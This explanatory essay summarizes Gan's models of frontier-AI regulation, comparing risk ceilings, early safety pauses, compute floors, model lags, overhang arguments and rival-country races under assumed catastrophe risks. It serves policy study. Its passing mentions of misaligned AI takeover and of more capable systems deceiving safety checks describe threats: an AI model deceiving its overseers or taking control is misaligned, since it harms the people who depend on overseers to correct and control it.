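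Nobody has measured this productivity, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The group judged that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a good system of risk assessment would cut it to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and solves for the productivity that gives 40 per cent. At this "fitted productivity", a month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The figure depends on the group's guesses and on Gan's assumption that the system acts like a pause, and every result below is expressed as a fraction of it. Lifland and colleagues describe their proposals as tentative.

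### Why some pairs of promises are impossible

The ceiling in the example is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 per cent each, which is close to the 1 per cent that the AI Futures Project used as an example. Four steps show how productive safety research has to be.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate a catastrophe would take 11 days on average.
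2. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of 57, so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. That is nearly six halvings.
3. Moving all computing power into safety research raises its share twentyfold but speeds up learning only 2.7 times. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. At the fitted productivity, S then rises by at most 0.236 a month, and reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.
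4. The deadline allows 30 months, the normal 18 plus 12. If productivity were below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value, even 30 months would be too short.

Below 0.57, no rule can meet both limits. At half the fitted productivity, the learning alone would take more than 34 months. The regulator would have to allow at least 16 months of delay instead of 12, or raise the ceiling from 0.049 to at least 0.082. Even these changes might not be enough, because the calculation ignores step risk and leaves no computing power for building the final model.

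The impossibility does not depend on the 75 per cent figure, which many researchers would call far too high. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger, the threshold remains 0.57. But a regulator who believed the 25 per cent figure might well keep the old ceiling. By the same four steps, the final hazard would then be only about 12 times the ceiling, and the threshold would fall to about 0.35. So how hard it is to keep both promises depends on how much safer than full speed the ceiling requires development to be.

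A monthly ceiling can also leave the total risk high. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The ceiling protects people only if the hazard stays well below it most of the time.

### Learning first, then repeating the old path

Gan offers one plan, called learn-then-replay, that can limit both danger and delay. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and its models get no more capable. Then it follows the full-speed path exactly a year late.

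The second part needs a smaller share of the company's computing power because that power keeps growing. After a year the company has four times as much, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety research. Every level of capability arrives 12 months late, which just meets the deadline, and the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

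The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step risk, which the four steps leave out. At full pace, step risk doubles the final hazard, so researchers have to halve it once more. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, nobody knows whether any rule would work.

At 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI over five years. The table compares learn-then-replay with two versions that sacrifice less of this value.

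| Plan | Productivity needed | Risk at fitted productivity | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare computing to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40 per cent to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| Learn for 12 months, then 5 per cent to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore save customers a lot. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could choose the second plan, which costs less than a third as much over five years.

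The first plan would be harder than the 13 per cent loss makes it sound, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss looks small because computing grows so fast that the first two years contain only about 7 per cent of the five-year total. The model also assumes that a company with no customers would pay for twice as many chips every six months, and it is hard to see how it could.

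The plan also depends on how well safety knowledge carries over to more advanced models. If half of it became useless by the time models reached the final level, learn-then-replay would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity, and no rule could work with less than 0.49. The assumption about carry-over may be the most doubtful in the basic model, since a method for detecting deception in a weak system could easily fail on one that is much better at deceiving. If progress took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the plan would need a productivity of only 0.59, but it would give up 43 per cent of five-year services.

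### When to pause

Learn-then-replay puts the whole pause at the start. To test whether that is the best time, Gan calculates the benefit and harm of a month's pause at each date. The benefit is the knowledge the pause adds, multiplied by the hazard still ahead. The harm is the state hazard of standing still for that month.

At the start, a month of standing still adds 0.086 to S and the hazard still ahead is 1.386, so the benefit is 0.119. The harm is only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. The net value falls as development continues and reaches zero just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep around, and most of the steps that the new knowledge could have made safer have already happened.

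In Gan's basic model, if a company pauses for a year at the beginning, moves its capability research into safety and then follows its old path, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. No later start does better. Bostrom prefers a late pause because he thinks researchers learn more from stronger systems. But starting at once is still best when Gan assumes that the productivity of safety research triples by the end. The best start moves to about month 9 only if half of the earlier knowledge also fades, and even then a late pause leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate one.

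A ceiling can rule out the best date for a pause, because a pause cannot undo an earlier breach. In the case with tripling productivity and fading knowledge, a 12-month pause can meet a ceiling of 0.15 a month only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, too much of the knowledge fades before the company builds its most dangerous models, and if it begins later, the company has already broken the ceiling. No 12-month pause of this kind can meet the original ceiling of 0.0492.

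### Six rules compared

Gan also compares six rules based on the options that the AI Futures Project listed for the US government:

- Compute floors require minimum shares of computing for customers and safety, which leaves 7.7 per cent for capability research.
- A safety pause stops capability research for a year and gives its computing to safety.
- A customer pause stops both kinds of research and gives all the computing to customers.
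- A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the hazard under the cap, and moves the freed computing into safety.
- A model lag makes researchers use older models, 21 months old in the main example.
- A safety floor takes computing from customers and leaves capability research alone.

The table shows how each rule changes the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, when full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk. In the first two columns, Gan sets every rule to cause a year's delay, except the safety floor, which causes none. In the last column, the rules keep their settings from the first column.

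| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Safety pause | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Customer pause | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | Development never finishes |
| Model lag | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Safety floor | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

Rules that fix how companies divide their computing make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. A risk ceiling limits the monthly hazard, but the length of the delay depends on productivity. If the regulator keeps the original ceiling and productivity is half the fitted value, the delay grows from 12 months to 25. At a quarter of the fitted value, it grows to 52 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the ceiling acts as a fixed cut-off and the company can never build the final model. It stays just below a level where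 the hazard is 0.0492 a month, or about a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe each year.

The ceiling does badly in the table because it has no effect until about month 13. It then holds the company back when its models are already dangerous, so state risk builds up for many extra months. The model lag has the same fault. Compute floors and the safety pause start adding to safety knowledge early, when waiting still adds little risk.

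This is strong evidence against waiting for the ceiling to bind, but much weaker evidence against ceilings themselves. The company in the table does no extra safety work until the ceiling forces it to. At the fitted productivity, a company that used learn-then-replay would obey the same ceiling with a 2 per cent risk instead of 64.5 per cent. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by combining a ceiling with a minimum amount of early safety research. The 64.5 per cent is also well above the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of risk limits would bring the chance down to about 40 per cent. Either the group assumed that companies would prepare in advance, or its judgment is inconsistent with the model.

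Extra safety research takes computing from other uses in every version. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by the same author, examines whether that computing should come from customers or capability research. Taking it from customers alone is better only if they will receive a large enough share of computing once the frontier is complete. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

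### Does a halt lead to a jump?

Learn-then-replay relies on computing power that accumulates while a company waits. Many opponents of a pause see this accumulation as the greatest danger of pausing. Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that governments would probably not halt work on chips, which have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance per dollar of graphics chips doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power per dollar after a ten-year halt. If the halt ended all at once, they could immediately train far more capable models, and researchers would lose the chance to use each generation of AI to help test a slightly stronger one. Lifting the halt gradually would only partly solve this, because the computing power available to developers would still grow faster than it would have without a halt.

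At that rate, a one-year halt would improve value for money by only about a third. Gan assumes that a company's computing quadruples in a year, so most of the growth would have to come from buying more chips. For a short pause, the size of the overhang therefore depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips. It also depends on what the halt covers. If a government stopped only the largest training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods, and developers could use both those methods and the new chips when the halt ended.

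AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for past examples of such jumps. The research group examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, covering 21 detailed case studies and a database of 135 entries. It found no good example of a technology that returned rapidly to its old trend after an outside event had stopped its progress while an important input kept improving.

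The closest example of overhang, a jump in progress after a delay, was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts to break it, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the pre-war trend before stalling again. Optical cables showed a clearer jump, but the delay before it was technical, because engineers had to make three changes at once. In an online discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, someone suggested the US navy between the world wars as another example. The reply was that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, and that the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

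AI Impacts gives several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people leave a field they expect to stay restricted, and the talented people are slow to return. A halt can also reduce demand for the inputs a field uses. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so chipmakers would probably improve them more slowly during a pause.

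The search is only modest evidence against a jump, because very few of the technologies in those graphs went through an imposed halt that later ended completely. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that progress in many fields depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on computing, which keeps getting cheaper during a halt. The reasons AI Impacts gives are more persuasive for a long ban with no clear end than for a one-year pause with a fixed end date, since investors and engineers would have little reason to leave during such a short pause.

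The argument about demand also affects learn-then-replay. If the company stopped buying chips during its year of learning and resumed afterwards, it would need half its computing to repeat the old path, as it did originally. By the paper's equations, the productivity the plan requires would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78, making the plan harder to rely on but still workable.

The model produces an overhang if the company keeps buying chips during the pause and then goes back to using half its computing for capability research. Research resumes at twice the normal speed for that stage, and the company reaches the final level in about 11 months instead of 18. But the faster progress makes people slightly safer. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company spends less time at the levels where its AI models are most dangerous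 to keep around.

That result depends on step risk being proportional to pace. If step risk rose with the square of pace, as it would if new technologies were dangerous in combination, the same pause would raise the risk by about 3 points. Whether a jump is harmful and whether slowing down is useful both depend on how step risk changes with pace, which is unknown.

Learn-then-replay prevents the jump by limiting capability research to an eighth of the company's computing. This is a good answer to Belrose, but it assumes that companies obey the limit, which somebody has to enforce. The temptation to cheat would be strong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies, each of which gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger it creates. They finish in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule on research. The White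 House Accord does not slow them in this model, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

Cheating would also be hard to detect, since inspectors would have to tell a small amount of capability research from a very large amount of safety research. Dean and Larsen hope strict audits could keep the error to 6 percentage points. With that error, a company allowed to use 12.5 per cent of its computing for capability research might use 18.5 per cent, and its models would improve about 22 per cent faster than the plan allowed.

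### A rival that reacts

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* represents the rival only as a calendar date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models it as a country that starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

With both countries racing, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent. Putting the risk ceiling on the leader alone raises that chance to 97 per cent, although the same ceiling would reduce the danger if the leader had no rival. The leader slows down when its models are already very capable, and the rival catches up with less safety knowledge, so two dangerous programmes run side by side for longer. A model lag raises the chance to 87 per cent for the same reason. Compute floors that leave 5 per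 cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety reduce the chance to 41 per cent. For a country with a close competitor, this result is a better reason to prefer early safety work than any result from the single-company model.

If both countries pause for two years and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7 per cent. This figure assumes that the first country to reach the final level also removes the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to intervene. Without that assumption, the chance is 79 per cent, because the second country remains dangerous until it reaches the final level too.

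Growing computing power also makes a joint pause harder to keep. A rival that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year, it would have more computing power and need only 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7. Each side would have less time to notice and respond, so inspections would need to be more intensive and expensive. In Gan's example, inspections are worth their cost to both countries for about 19 months, or almost 32 months if they cost half as much. The payoffs behind these two periods are invented, but the problem is real for Plan A, which would pause frontier development for five years.
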